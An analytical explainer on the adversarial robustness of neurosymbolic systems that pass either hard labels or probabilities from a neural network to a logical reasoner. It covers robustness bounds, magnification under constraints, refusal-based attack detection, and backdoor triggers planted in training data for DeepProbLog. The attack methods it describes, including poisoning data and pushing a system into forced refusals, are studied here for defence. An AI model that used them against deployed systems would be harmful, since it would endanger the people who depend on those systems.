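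Suppose someone gradually lowers the 0.8. The probability of "A true, B false" falls smoothly, but it remains the most probable combination until the 0.8 reaches 0.6. There it ties with "A false, B true", at 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30. Any further drop reverses the values of both variables at once.

The answer can jump in both designs, but at different inputs. A hard-label system can change its answer only when some concept crosses its own threshold. A soft system changes its answer when the combined probability crosses the final threshold, even if every concept's probability is far from 0.5.

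### A limit on how far the answer can move

For one broad class of soft systems, a theorem limits the movement of the final probabilities. It comes from Chen and Zhao (2025), in *Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Neural Probabilistic Circuits*. In these systems, a neural network recognises concepts such as the colour and shape of a road sign. A probabilistic circuit, which is an arrangement of sums and products for computing probabilities, then supplies the probability of each answer given the concepts. The system combines the two:

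P(y | x) = the sum, over all concept combinations a, of P(a | x) × P(y | a)

Here x is the image and y is an answer. The reasoner is the factor P(y | a), which does not depend on the image. If the reasoner is a strict logical rule, this factor is always 0 or 1.

The theorem measures change by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. It is half the sum of the absolute changes in the probabilities of all the outcomes. For a yes-or-no concept, it is the size of the change in the probability of "yes", so a move from 0.12 to 0.14 is a distance of 0.02.

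The theorem, number 3.4 in the paper, consists of two inequalities:

change in the answer ≤ change in the joint distribution of all concepts ≤ sum of the changes in the individual concepts

Chen and Zhao state it for the worst perturbation within the attacker's budget, averaged over images. The proof has four steps.

1. Take one answer y. Its probability changes by the sum, over all combinations a, of P(y | a) times the change in P(a | x). Some of these terms are positive and others negative, so they partly cancel. Ignoring the signs can only make the total larger.
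2. Add up these totals over all the answers. For any one combination a, the values of P(y | a) add up to 1, so the change in that combination counts exactly once. Halving both sides gives the first inequality.
3. Now assume that the system finds the probability of a combination by multiplying the probabilities of its concepts. If two of these change from p₁ and p₂ to p₁′ and p₂′, the product changes by (p₁′ − p₁) × p₂′ + p₁ × (p₂′ − p₂). Ignore the signs again and add up over all combinations. The factors p₂′ and p₁ each add up to 1 and drop out, which leaves one term per concept. With more concepts, the same argument changes them one at a time. This gives the second inequality.
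4. These inequalities hold for every altered image, so they hold for the worst one. A single perturbation cannot do more damage in total than a separate worst perturbation for each concept would, so the second inequality survives too. Averaging over images preserves both.

Only step 3 needs the concepts to be independent given the image, meaning that once the image is known, the value of one concept gives no information about another. Without this assumption, the second inequality can fail completely. Suppose a system models two concepts jointly, giving probability 0.5 to both being true and 0.5 to both being false. A perturbation then moves all the probability to the two cases where they differ, with 0.5 on each. Each concept is still true with probability 0.5, so the individual changes add up to zero, but the probability that the concepts have the same value falls from 1 to 0.

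A system that multiplies separate concept probabilities cannot express such a link. The theorem describes the system's own calculation, so it holds even if the real concepts are related. In that case the probabilities may be inaccurate, but the limit on how far they can move still applies. Chen and Zhao suggest modelling the concepts jointly to capture their relations, but this would lose the second half of the guarantee.

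They conclude that robustness depends only on the recognition network, not on the circuit. This is true of the upper limit on the answer's movement, which does not involve the reasoner, but the actual movement also depends on the rule. *Strong data processing inequalities and Φ-Sobolev inequalities for discrete channels*, a 2014 paper on information theory, gives the exact worst-case factor by which a fixed reasoner multiplies a change in its input. This factor, the Dobrushin coefficient, is the largest total variation distance between the reasoner's answers to any two concept combinations. If a reasoner stops with probability 0.9 for a red light and 0.2 otherwise, the coefficient is 0.7, so a change of 0.1 in the probability of red moves the answer by 0.07. A strict logical rule with more than one possible answer has a coefficient of 1, so it is not guaranteed to shrink a change.

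The theorem also applies to hard labels if we treat each label as a distribution with all its probability on one class. The distance for each concept is then 0 until its label switches and 1 afterwards. Total variation distance never exceeds 1, so a single switched label makes the limit useless.

### Five unlikely hazards

A small movement in the probabilities can still be enough to change a decision. Suppose a car brakes if the probability that at least one of five hazards is present exceeds 0.5. The network gives each hazard a probability of 0.12, and the reasoner treats the hazards as independent. The probability of at least one hazard is

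1 − 0.88⁵ = 0.472

so the car does not brake. An attacker now raises each probability from 0.12 to 0.14:

1 − 0.86⁵ = 0.530

The car brakes unnecessarily, even though the answer moved by 0.057, which is within the theorem's limit of 5 × 0.02 = 0.10. With hard labels, all five hazards are labeled "absent" before and after the attack, so the car keeps going. To change that, the attacker would have to raise the probability of at least one hazard from 0.12 to 0.5.

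An L∞ budget suits this kind of attack because it limits each pixel separately. If the network detects the five hazards from different parts of the image, the attacker can use the full budget on every part.

The slope of the soft answer with respect to one hazard's probability equals the probability that the other four hazards are absent, because that hazard decides the outcome only when the others are absent. This probability is 0.88⁴ = 0.60, so raising all five hazard probabilities by 0.02 should move the answer by roughly 5 × 0.02 × 0.60 = 0.06, close to the exact figure.

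The soft system becomes more sensitive to small changes as the list of hazards grows. With n equally likely hazards, the answer reaches 0.5 when each one has a probability of 1 − 0.5^(1/n). That is 0.129 for five hazards, 0.067 for ten and 0.014 for fifty. If a rule instead requires every item on a list to be true, such as "go only if all five checks pass", the answer falls to 0.5 when each item's probability drops below 1 by the same amount.

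The hard-label system is steadier in this example, but if the original probabilities are accurate, a hazard is present in 47% of such scenes and the hard-label car drives on in all of them. A real designer would probably want the car to brake at a much lower probability than 0.5. Lowering the threshold would move the point at which a small input change flips the soft system's decision, but wouldn't remove it.

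### Two detectors out of three

Suppose a system acts if at least two of three detectors fire, and the network gives them probabilities of 0.51, 0.51 and 0.05. The hard labels are "yes", "yes" and "no", so the system acts. If an attacker lowers the first probability to 0.49, only one "yes" remains and the system does not act.

For independent detectors, the soft answer is

P(at least two) = p₁p₂ + p₁p₃ + p₂p₃ − 2p₁p₂p₃

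This is 0.285 before the attack and 0.275 afterwards. The soft system would not have acted in either case.

The first detector matters only if exactly one of the other two fires, which has a probability of 0.51, so the soft answer moves by about half of the 0.02 change. The hard-label reasoner treats the other labels, "yes" and "no", as certain, so the first detector always decides the outcome. The reasoner's original decision to act was also poorly supported, because two labels each barely more likely than not are both right only 26% of the time.

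Soft outputs do not always prevent this kind of flip. If the third probability is 0.49 instead of 0.05, the same attack moves the soft answer from 0.505 to 0.495, and the decision changes in both designs.

### When a constraint magnifies the change

The theorem assumes a fixed reasoner, one that treats each concept combination in the same way whatever the image. A reasoner that conditions on a constraint does not satisfy this assumption, because it drops some combinations and rescales the rest, as the digit reader did with the clerk's sum. Teso (2020), in *Does Symbolic Knowledge Prevent Adversarial Fooling?*, writes this for a constraint φ as

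P(a | x, φ) = P(a | x) / Z if a satisfies φ, and 0 otherwise

Z is the total probability of all the combinations that satisfy φ, and so the probability the network assigns to the constraint holding. Z depends on the image, and dividing by it can magnify a small change.

Suppose Z is 0.02, made up of 0.012 for combinations that mean "stop" and 0.008 for combinations that mean "go". After rescaling, the probability of "stop" is 0.012 / 0.02 = 0.60. If an attack moves 0.005 from the "stop" combinations to the "go" combinations, that probability falls to 0.007 / 0.02 = 0.35. Rescaling has multiplied the change of 0.005 by 1/Z, or 50, to give a change of 0.25.

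Two cameras view the same traffic light, and the constraint is that they must agree on whether it is red. The first camera's network gives red a probability of 0.992, and the second gives it 0.012. The probability that both are red is 0.992 × 0.012 = 0.0119, and the probability that neither is red is 0.008 × 0.988 = 0.0079. Rescaling these two values to sum to 1 gives red a probability of 0.60. If an attacker lowers both network probabilities by 0.005, to 0.987 and 0.007, the rescaled probability of red drops to 0.35. For a fixed reasoner, the theorem would have limited the change to 0.01.

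The hard labels are "red" and "not red" both before and after the attack. A hard-label reasoner finds the same contradiction each time.

The factor 1/Z is also the largest possible. P and P′ are the probabilities before and after an attack, Z and Z′ are their totals over the permitted combinations, and d is the distance between the two distributions. The rescaled probability of any permitted event B falls by P(B)/Z − P′(B)/Z′. If Z is at least as large as Z′, replacing Z′ with Z can only increase this difference, so the fall is at most (P(B) − P′(B))/Z, which is at most d/Z. If the rescaled probability of B rises, that of its complement falls by the same amount, so the same limit applies. If Z′ is larger, swapping "before" and "after" gives a limit of d/Z′.

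Most constraints magnify changes much less than this. For the clerk's sum of 13, Z was 0.405, so the factor is at most about 2.5. Magnification can become dangerously large when the network assigns a very low probability to the constraint holding.

The same pattern appears in Bayesian inference more generally, where Z measures how well the prior assumptions predicted the data. *On the Local Lipschitz Stability of Bayesian Inverse Problems* (Sprungk, 2019) derives upper limits on how far conclusions can move when the assumptions or data change slightly, and these limits grow as Z falls. Upper limits alone could overstate the sensitivity, but *Upper and lower bounds for local Lipschitz stability of Bayesian posteriors* (2025) adds lower limits that also point to growing sensitivity.

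### Sensitivity analysis of Bayesian networks

Teso suggests studying attacks on these systems with methods that Hei Chan and Adnan Darwiche developed for Bayesian networks. In *When do Numbers Really Matter?* (2002), they ask how precisely experts need to estimate the probabilities in such a network.

In one example, someone reports that people are leaving a building, but there is no smoke. The network gives a probability of 0.50 that someone has tampered with the alarm and 0.03 that there is a fire. Raising the initial probability of tampering from 0.02 to 0.036 is enough to raise its final probability from 0.50 to 0.65. The answer changes by 0.15, about nine times as much as the input.

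Chan and Darwiche prove a limit on this effect. If p is the probability of a yes-or-no input and q is the probability of the answer, then

change in q per unit change in p ≤ q(1 − q) / (p(1 − p))

The limit is highest when p is close to 0 or 1 and q is close to 0.5. In the two-camera example, q is 0.60, and the limit is about 30 for the camera at 0.992 and about 20 for the one at 0.012. These add up to the factor of 50 found above. They match it exactly because Chan and Darwiche use the same constraint, that two variables must be equal, to prove that their limit can be reached.

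They also use it to show that no constant limit would work. If one variable is true with probability ε and the other with probability 1 − ε, the answer is 0.5. Lowering the first probability from ε to exactly 0, while leaving the second unchanged, changes the answer to 0, however small ε was. Softmax never produces an exact 0, but a computer may round a very small probability down to 0.

The problem looks less severe when changes are measured in log-odds, which are ln(p/(1 − p)) for an event with probability p. Chan and Darwiche prove that the log-odds of the answer never change by more than the log-odds of the input. For a yes-or-no concept, the network's raw score is the log-odds, so conditioning on a constraint does not magnify changes in the scores.

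In the two-camera example, lowering 0.992 to 0.987 reduces the first score by 0.49, and lowering 0.012 to 0.007 reduces the second by 0.54. The log-odds of the answer fall by the sum, 1.03. This close to 0 or 1, changing a probability by just 0.005 takes a considerable change in the score. The same reduction of 0.49 would take a probability of 0.62 down to 0.50. So the attacker gets a large effect from a small change in probability, but still has to change the scores substantially.

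Total variation distance is therefore a poor guide when a reasoner conditions on a constraint. Chan and Darwiche propose another measure in *A distance measure for bounding probabilistic belief change*. It divides each combination's probability after the change by its probability before, then subtracts the logarithm of the smallest ratio from the logarithm of the largest. In the camera example, "both red" falls to 0.58 times its old probability and "neither red" rises to 1.63 times, which gives a distance of ln(1.63 / 0.58) = 1.03, while the total variation distance is only 0.005. Chan and Darwiche's measure bounds the change in any conclusion, including one reached by conditioning. It also covers soft evidence, where an observation is given as a probability instead of a definite fact, as it is by a neural network.

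### Which rules suit which interface?

Both designs use the same network, so we can compare them by how far its scores must move before the decision changes. In the table below, every concept's score can move by up to the same amount, in whichever direction does the most damage.

| Rule and concept probabilities | Hard labels | Soft outputs |
|---|---|---|
| At least one of five hazards, each 0.12 | 1.99 | 0.09 |
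| At least two of three detectors: 0.51, 0.51 and 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.70 |
| Two cameras must agree: 0.992 and 0.012 | 4.41 (until then, a contradiction) | 0.20 |

Hard labels give a steadier answer than probabilities when a rule combines many concepts that are each well away from their thresholds but whose probabilities together leave the answer in doubt. This is common when a rule has a long list of alternatives, any one of which is enough, or a long list of conditions that must all hold. Hard labels are steadier here because they ignore the accumulated doubt, which is useful only if that doubt is mostly noise.

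Soft outputs are steadier than hard labels when one or two concepts are close to their thresholds but the overall answer is not. This can happen with voting and counting rules, because the other votes often decide the outcome or leave it clearly unlikely. It can also happen with a rule that infers danger from any hazard on a list. If one hazard has a probability of 0.51 and four others have 0.3, lowering the first to 0.49 removes the only "present" label, while the soft probability of danger stays close to 0.88.

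For some rules, the choice makes no difference to the decision. Suppose a reasoner must determine whether an odd number of independent concepts are true. The probability of "odd" is

(1 − (1 − 2p₁)(1 − 2p₂) … (1 − 2pₙ)) / 2

Each factor 1 − 2p is negative when p is above 0.5, so the answer exceeds 0.5 exactly when an odd number of concepts have probabilities above 0.5. Hard labels give the same decision. The soft version still shows how uncertain the answer is, but both decisions flip at the same input.

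When the reasoner applies constraints, the choice between hard labels and probabilities depends on Z. If Z is close to 1, conditioning barely magnifies changes in the network's outputs, and soft outputs can correct a doubtful concept at little risk. If Z is very small, a soft reasoner may give a definite-looking answer based on combinations to which the network assigns almost no probability, whereas a hard-label reasoner often meets a contradiction and can stop. A soft reasoner has to compute Z anyway, so it can have a similar safeguard by refusing to answer when Z falls below a chosen minimum. However, an attacker who can push Z below that minimum could then force it to refuse.

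## Do logical rules contain a perception error or spread it?

A rule that links two concepts lets evidence about one change the reading of the other. In the clerk's example, this corrected a misread digit. If an attacker alters one image, the same link can spread the resulting error to an unaltered image.

### One altered image, two wrong digits

Teso demonstrates this with two handwritten digits between 1 and 4 that must add up to 5. The rule is true, so what follows does not result from a false rule. It permits four pairs: 1 and 4, 2 and 3, 3 and 2, and 4 and 1.

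The images show a 1 and a 4. The network is fairly sure of the first, but the second is so unclear that all four digits get nearly the same probability. An attacker then alters only the first image:

| Digit | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First image | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| First image after the attack | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Second image, not attacked | 0.2497 | 0.2497 | 0.2497 | 0.2510 |

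Before the attack, a system without the rule picks the most probable digit for each image and gets both right. A soft reasoner that applies the rule drops the forbidden pairs, which leaves two with any probability:

- 1 and 4, with probability 0.9 × 0.2510 = 0.2259
- 2 and 3, with probability 0.1 × 0.2497 = 0.0250

After rescaling, the correct pair has a probability of 0.90, compared with 0.23 without the rule.

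After the attack, the system without the rule outputs 2 and 4, so it gets one digit wrong. In the soft reasoner, the probability of 1 and 4 falls to 0.1 × 0.2510 = 0.0251, and the probability of 2 and 3 rises to 0.9 × 0.2497 = 0.2247. It outputs 2 and 3 with a probability of 0.90 after normalization, and gets both digits wrong.

The second image supplies almost no evidence, so in effect the reasoner finds its digit by subtracting the first digit from 5. An attacker who controls the first image therefore controls both answers, and can get the second digit read as a 1 just by making the first look like a 4. Teso warns that knowing the rules may help attackers design targeted attacks of this kind.

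Teso also argues that protecting one network is not enough, because an error in any of the others can spread. Even protecting all of them may fail, since a single lucky attack would still affect the rest of the model. Teso proposes training the whole model against attacks while using Chan and Darwiche's methods to keep the probabilities of competing answers well apart, but expects this to be computationally demanding and does not test it.

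### The same attack on hard labels

Teso considers only probabilistic reasoners, but the example also works with hard labels. The labels are 1 and 4 before the attack and 2 and 4 afterwards. Since 2 and 4 add up to 6, the attacked labels break the rule and the system can reject them.

The attack only lowers Z, the soft reasoner's probability that the rule holds, from 0.251 to 0.250, so no practical alarm based on Z would catch it. When all four digits are about equally likely for the second image, Z is about a quarter whatever the first image shows.

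However, the hard-label system reads the second image correctly only by luck, because 4 leads the other digits by just 0.0013. If 3 had led by the same amount, the system would have rejected the untouched images as 1 and 3, and accepted the attacked ones as 2 and 3. On images this unclear, a well-calibrated network's top digit is right only about a quarter of the time. The check would then reject roughly three-quarters of the untouched pairs and a similar share of the attacked ones, so a rejection would be almost no evidence of an attack.

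Suppose instead that the second image is clear, with probabilities of 0, 0, 0.05 and 0.95 for the four digits. (These numbers are not Teso's.) After the same attack on the first image, the permitted pairs have these probabilities:

- 1 and 4: 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.095
- 2 and 3: 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045

The soft reasoner recovers the correct pair, giving it a probability of 0.095 / 0.14 = 0.68. The hard labels are still 2 and 4, and they don't show whether the 2 should be a 1 or the 4 should be a 3. Z is also informative this time, since it falls from 0.86 to 0.14. A cautious designer might want the soft reasoner to refuse to answer when Z is this low, even though its answer here would have been right.

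The attacker's task can again be measured by how far the network's scores have to move, here the gap between the first image's scores for 1 and 2:

| Outcome | Change needed in the gap |
|---|---|
| Hard labels contradict each other, so the system refuses | 2.20 |
| Soft reasoner refuses because Z is below a minimum of 0.2 | 3.81 |
| Soft reasoner with no minimum answers "2 and 3" | 5.14 |

When the second image is clear, an attacker who can alter only the first image cannot get a wrong answer past either check. But the attacker can force a refusal with a much smaller change if the network passes hard labels rather than probabilities. With the unclear second image, Z stayed at 0.25, so the minimum of 0.2 would not have helped.

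### What can a system do with a contradiction?

Such a check detects only errors that break a rule. If an attacker alters both images so that the labels are 2 and 3, the check passes. The number of simultaneous errors it can detect depends on how many labels differ between permitted combinations. The rule "stop if there is a red light or a pedestrian" permits every combination of its two concepts, so it can never reveal that either was misread.

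A hard-label system that finds a contradiction can change the labels instead of giving no answer. *Tunneling Neural Perception and Logic Reasoning through Abductive Learning* (2018) describes a system whose network reads images of equations as discrete symbols. If the symbols do not fit the rules, the logical part replaces some of them with symbols that do, and the network then trains on the revised version. In Teso's example, this repair could change 2 and 4 to the correct 1 and 4, but it could equally change them to 2 and 3, which adds a second error. Hard labels therefore keep the mistake in that example from spreading only if the system gives no answer when it finds the contradiction.

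Another response is to ignore the sources that seem unreliable. In *Adversarially Robust Abductive Fusion of Pre-trained Transformer-based Perception Models*, Leiva, Ma and colleagues (2026) combine the labels of six networks that detect objects in simulated aerial images. Their main rule is that an object can have only one label. For each class, a program selects which networks' labels to accept. It accepts as many predictions as possible while keeping conflicts below a set limit. Learned rules also filter out predictions that look unlike the network's training examples.

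The researchers simulated an attack in which several networks agree on the same wrong label, which can let that label win a vote. With 90% of labels flipped, the method had an F1 score of 0.42, compared with 0.35 for a plurality vote. F1 accounts for both missed and false detections and has a maximum of 1. Without an attack, the method's score was within 0.005 of the best voting scheme's. These scores are probably optimistic, because the researchers first used the correct annotations to delete every detection that matched no real object, and a deployed system has no such annotations.

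### Refusing to answer

Melacci, Ciravegna and colleagues (2020), in *Domain Knowledge Alleviates Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Label Classifiers*, tested refusal against attacks on photographs. Their networks predict many categories at once, and the rules relate these categories, for instance "an animal that flies and lays eggs is a bird". The system converts each rule into a penalty, which for this one is

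penalty = fly × lays eggs × (1 − bird)

With scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, the penalty is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.504. With hard labels, it would be either 0 or 1. The system adds up the penalties for all its rules and refuses to answer if the total exceeds a limit, set so that it would refuse no more than about 10% of ordinary images.

The results below are for photographs of animals, using a network that had also learned from the rules during training. They give its accuracy in naming the species:

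| Images | No refusal | With refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 99.1% | 93.2% |
| Attack developed on a substitute network, ignoring the rules | 76.7% | 98.3% |
| White-box attack towards chosen wrong species, ignoring the rules | 18.0% | 97.3% |
| White-box attack towards any wrong species, ignoring the rules | 51.1% | 66.6% |
| White-box attack that also tries to satisfy the rules | 31.7% | 60.7% |

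Refusal helps against every attack, but much less against an attacker who knows the rules. It also helps less against the white-box attack towards any wrong species, which doesn't use the rules but produces such confident mistakes that the other categories often change to match the wrong species. Attacks on CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures whose rules mostly link each class to its group, also often changed the group along with the class. There, refusal raised accuracy against the rule-aware attacker only from 31.4% to 37.6%.

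How well a rule contains an error also depends on its form. An attacker can satisfy "if A, then B" by suppressing A, because the rule then holds whether or not B is true. Melacci and colleagues therefore gave ten times the usual weight to rules that force the network to choose a species.

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proves that refusal and correct classification are closely related goals. Suppose a system accepts ordinary images and never accepts a wrong answer for any image within distance ε of one. We could then classify an image that an attacker has moved by up to ε/2 by searching everything within ε/2 of it for an image that the system accepts, and using the label the system gives that image. The search must succeed because the original image is within range and the system accepts it. Any image the search finds is within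 ε of the original, so its label is correct.

This search would take far too long to be useful in practice, but it helps test whether a detector's claimed performance is plausible. Tramèr applied this test to 14 published detectors and found that the claims for 12 of them implied classifiers far more robust than any then known. A rule check is also a detector, so a claim that it catches almost every attack of a given size deserves the same suspicion.

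### Refusal as the attacker's goal

The accuracies above count a refused attack as a correct answer. For the white-box attack towards chosen species, the network named 18.0% of the images correctly without refusal, so refusals must account for at least 79 percentage points of the 97.3% accuracy. An attacker who wanted to stop the system from answering would have succeeded on about four images in five.

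*Robust Adversarial Classification via Abstaining* (2021) uses a similar measure, in which an attack does harm only if the system gives a wrong answer instead of abstaining. This makes sense when a person can easily take over, for example by reading a form that the software has rejected, but less so for a car on a motorway, where a refusal might lead to an emergency stop. *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* (2023) instead counts refusals caused by an attacker as losses, with a penalty that depends on how much the attacker changed the input.

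On that view, a strict hard-label check has a serious weakness because it refuses as soon as one label crosses its threshold and breaks a rule, so an attacker can target whichever concept has the smallest margin. A soft reasoner with a minimum for Z can tolerate some disagreement, but the designer has to choose that minimum, and a lower one lets more wrong answers through.

### Backdoors and the answers that rules permit

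Rules can also limit an attacker who tampers with the training data. Corallo, Conti and colleagues (2026), in *Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?*, planted backdoors in DeepProbLog and in ordinary neural networks. Each pair of systems had the same image-reading layers and training data, but the ordinary network produced its answer with a learned final layer, while DeepProbLog used a logic program.

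The attacker added a trigger to the image in 10% of the training examples and replaced the correct answer with a target answer. The researchers tried four triggers: a small patch (BadNet), a slight warping of the image (WaNet), a faint change to its frequencies (FTrojan) and a reflection like one in a window (ReFool). They ran each experiment with five random seeds.

In two of the four tasks, the system adds or multiplies a handwritten digit and a number that it receives directly, which the attacker cannot change. In the third, it identifies an item of clothing, using the rule that the item must suit the same season as a second, given item and go on a different part of the body. In the fourth, it reads 21 yes-or-no concepts from a road scene and derives whether to go forward, stop, turn left or turn right.

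The attack success rate in this study is the share of inputs for which the trigger produces the target, among those that the backdoored system answers correctly without the trigger. These are the results for the patch:

| Task and target | Ordinary network | DeepProbLog | Reachability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition: 0 | 0.999 | 0.079 | 0.100 |
| Addition: 9 | 0.998 | 0.098 | 0.105 |
| Addition: 13 | 0.999 | 0.101 | 0.105 |
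| Multiplication: 0 | 0.999 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| Multiplication: 13 | 0.599 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Clothing: bag | 0.999 | 0.816 | 0.812 |
| Clothing: ankle boot | 0.999 | 0.567 | 0.566 |
| Driving: forward | 0.979 | 0.973 | 1.000 |
| Driving: forward and stop | 0.997 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

The last column explains most of the differences. Corallo and colleagues define the reachability of a target as

R(target) = the maximum, over all concepts z, of the share of contexts c for which the rules derive the target from z and c

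The context is the part of the input that the attacker cannot change, such as the known number. Suppose the target is a sum of 9 and the trigger makes the network read every image as a 5. The sum is then 9 only when the known number is 4, which happens about one time in ten. A trigger for any other digit would succeed equally rarely, so the reachability is about 0.1. If the target is a product of 0, a trigger that makes the network read every image as a 0 works with any known number. A product of 13 is unreachable because no two digits multiply to 13.

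A bag suits every season and no other item goes on the same part of the body, so the clothing rules permit it with everything except another bag. The trigger produced "bag" at least 99.9% of the time with each of the other nine items, but never with a second bag. The overall rate of 0.816 is slightly above the bound, perhaps because of how the researchers averaged their runs.

In the driving task, every concept comes from the attacked image, so no clean context limits the attacker. The rules blocked only "forward and stop", which no combination of concepts can produce. They did not prevent the trigger from producing "forward" in scenes that called for something else, which is a more obvious danger. In 99.3% of cases, they also permitted "no action", an answer that never occurs in the original data.

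### Reading the low success rates

Corallo and colleagues' definition excludes inputs whose correct answer is already the target, but their counts seem to include them. When the known number is 0, every product is 0, yet the breakdown for target 0 counts 1,033 inputs with that known number. A trigger that does nothing can therefore score above zero. FTrojan failed to plant a working backdoor in the arithmetic tasks, but it scored 0.190 for a product of 0 and 0.101 for a sum of 9. Those answers are correct for 19 and 10 of the 100 possible pairs, respectively.

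DeepProbLog's 0.098 for a target sum of 9 is thus no higher than the score of a trigger with no effect. With a target sum of 0, the target appeared in 96.6% of cases when the known number was 0 and never otherwise. The trigger had made the network classify nearly every image as a 0, but the rule turned that error into the attacker's answer only one time in ten.

In the other nine cases, the attacker missed the target, but the answer was still wrong. For example, if the image shows a 7 and the known number is 5, reading the 7 as a 0 changes the sum from 12 to 5. Triggered images also formed a separate cluster inside DeepProbLog's network even when the attacker had altered only 1% of the training data, so the rules had not stopped the network from learning the trigger.

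This explains why the rules gave little protection when the attacker wanted any wrong answer. In these experiments, the poisoned examples shifted each answer to the next one, and any error counted as a success. With the patch, the attack's success rate for addition was 0.984 against the ordinary network and 0.926 against DeepProbLog. The warping trigger succeeded more often against DeepProbLog (0.864) than against the ordinary network (0.556). In the driving task, the patch succeeded about 95% of the time against both.

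Multiplication was the exception, with 0.833 for the ordinary network and 0.006 for DeepProbLog under the warping trigger. Corallo and colleagues attribute this to the large number of possible products, which makes it hard to learn a shift that fits the rules. The difficulty may arise because reading every digit as one higher always adds 1 to a sum, but adds the known number to a product.

### Would hard labels change the result?

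The study did not include a hard-label version, but we can work out that replacing the trained network's probabilities with labels would not change any answer or attack success rate in the two arithmetic tasks. Once the known number is fixed, each digit gives a different sum, so the most probable sum always comes from the most probable digit. The same is true of products, unless the known number is 0, when the product is always 0.

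In the clothing task, if the trigger makes an image look like a bag and the given item is also a bag, DeepProbLog drops the forbidden answer and chooses the most probable remaining item. A hard-label reasoner would find a contradiction and could refuse to answer. In the driving task, the two designs might disagree about individual scenes, but neither could output "forward and stop".

The reachability bound fits hard labels better than probabilities, because it assumes that the trigger always makes the network output the same concept. With hard labels, the bound still holds if the concept varies from image to image, as long as the variation does not depend on the context. A soft output can also break the assumption by spreading its probability over several concepts.

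Suppose a gate reads the colour of a badge. On weekdays, red opens the gate, blue calls a guard and green sounds an alarm. At weekends, blue and green open the gate and red calls a guard. No single colour opens the gate every day. Red opens it on five days out of seven, the most of any colour, so the reachability of "open" is 5/7. But a trigger could make the network output 0.4 for red and 0.3 each for blue and green. A soft reasoner that picks the most probable action would then open the gate every day. On weekdays, "open" would have a probability of 0.4, against 0.3 for each alternative, and at weekends it would have 0.6, against 0.4 for calling a guard. With hard labels, the same trigger would always give "red", and the gate would stay shut at weekends.

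Using hard labels in training might change more than using them in deployment. In a system that revises symbols to fit the known answer, a poisoned example with a known number of 4 and a sum of 9 would train the network to classify the triggered image as a 5. If the known number were 1, the same sum would train it to classify the image as an 8. Because these labels conflict, the network might not learn to associate the trigger with any one digit. With a product of 0, almost every poisoned example would train the network to classify the triggered image as a 0, and the backdoor would probably work as well as it did in DeepProbLog.

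The rules can also expose some poisoned examples before training starts, whichever interface the system uses. If the known number is 2 and the stated sum is 13, for instance, no digit can produce that sum. When all ten known numbers are equally common, checking for such impossible examples would reveal every example with a target product of 13, 90% of those with a target sum of 0 and 40% of those with a target sum of 13. It would reveal none with a target product of 0, the arithmetic target that the rules did least to block.

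All of these limits depend on an input that the attacker cannot change. Corallo and colleagues tested only tasks with a single image and left tasks with several images to future work. If both numbers in an addition came from images, an attacker could put the trigger on both. A trigger that makes the network classify an image as a 4 would then always give a sum of 8, and a separate trigger for each image could produce any sum from 0 to 18.

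## What have attacks on working systems shown?

The worked examples suggest that either interface can be the steadier one, depending on the rules. Almost all measurements on trained systems compare a system that has rules with a network that has none, so they don't show how much the choice of interface matters in practice. Richards and colleagues come closest to testing the interface itself, because they also varied how many proofs the reasoner kept.

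### Scallop against ordinary networks

Richards and colleagues built pairs of systems. In each pair, both systems read the input with the same kind of network. One then derived its answer with a Scallop program, and the other used learned layers. The tasks were:

- adding handwritten digits from two, three or five images
- counting how many of the images show a 3 or a 4
- naming the subject of a small photograph from the CIFAR-10 collection, using 11 concepts such as "has wheels"
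- identifying a plant from the shape, edge and texture of its leaf
- deciding whether a path connects two dots in an image, a task called Pathfinder
- recognising one of 13 spoken words from its phonemes, the basic sounds of speech

The white-box attacker used projected gradient descent, with an L∞ budget of 0.03 and 100 steps for the digits and photographs. The leaf systems lost all their accuracy at that budget, so the researchers reduced it to 0.007. The budget for speech was 0.001. The attack on Pathfinder also used 0.03 but took only 10 steps, because the Scallop version was slow to run.

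The attack success rate in this study is the share of the original accuracy that the attack destroys:

success = (accuracy − accuracy under attack) / accuracy

If accuracy falls from 80% to 60%, the success rate is 0.25. The ranges below cover the values of k used in training.

| Task | Ordinary network: accuracy | Ordinary network: success | Scallop: accuracy | Scallop: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
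| Sum of two digits | 0.984 | 0.080 | 0.986 | 0.045–0.049 |
| Sum of three digits | 0.975 | 0.181 | 0.978 | 0.066–0.067 |
| Sum of five digits | 0.283 | 0.991 | 0.963–0.968 | 0.104–0.113 |
| Counting 3s and 4s in five images | 0.975 | 0.314 | 0.981–0.985 | 0.071–0.090 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.772 | 0.972 | 0.708–0.715 | 0.943–0.973 |
| Leaves | 0.863 | 0.600 | 0.809–0.850 | 0.679–0.786 |
| Pathfinder | 0.726 | 0.713 | 0.727–0.734 | 0.971–0.990 |
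| Speech | 0.862 | 0.664 | 0.848–0.877 | 0.810–0.869 |

The contrast is most striking for sums of five digits, but that comparison is also the least fair, because the ordinary network had barely learned to add and was right only 28% of the time before the attack. Counting 3s and 4s is a better comparison because both systems started at about 98% accuracy. On that task, the attack removed 31% of the ordinary network's accuracy and at most 9% of Scallop's.

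A simple model accounts for Scallop's results on the sums. Suppose the attack makes the network misread each image with probability a, independently of the others. If we ignore errors that cancel out, the sum is right only when the network reads every digit correctly, so the attack on n images succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − a)ⁿ. The lower figure for two images, 0.045, gives a = 0.023. The formula then predicts 0.067 for three images and 0.109 for five, close to what Richards and colleagues measured. The program therefore seems to pass on the network's errors without adding any weakness of its own. For the ordinary network, the same calculation starts from 0.080 and predicts 0.118 and 0.188, well below the measured 0.181 and 0.991, so its learned version of addition must be vulnerable too.

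Scallop's advantage disappears on the other tasks. On CIFAR-10, the attack left both systems almost useless. Richards and colleagues write that the ordinary network stayed more accurate under attack, but the accuracy calculated from their figures is 2.2% for that network and between 1.9% and 4.1% for Scallop. On leaves and speech, Scallop lost a larger share of its accuracy than the ordinary network. A rule seems to help when it replaces an operation that a network learns badly, such as adding five numbers.

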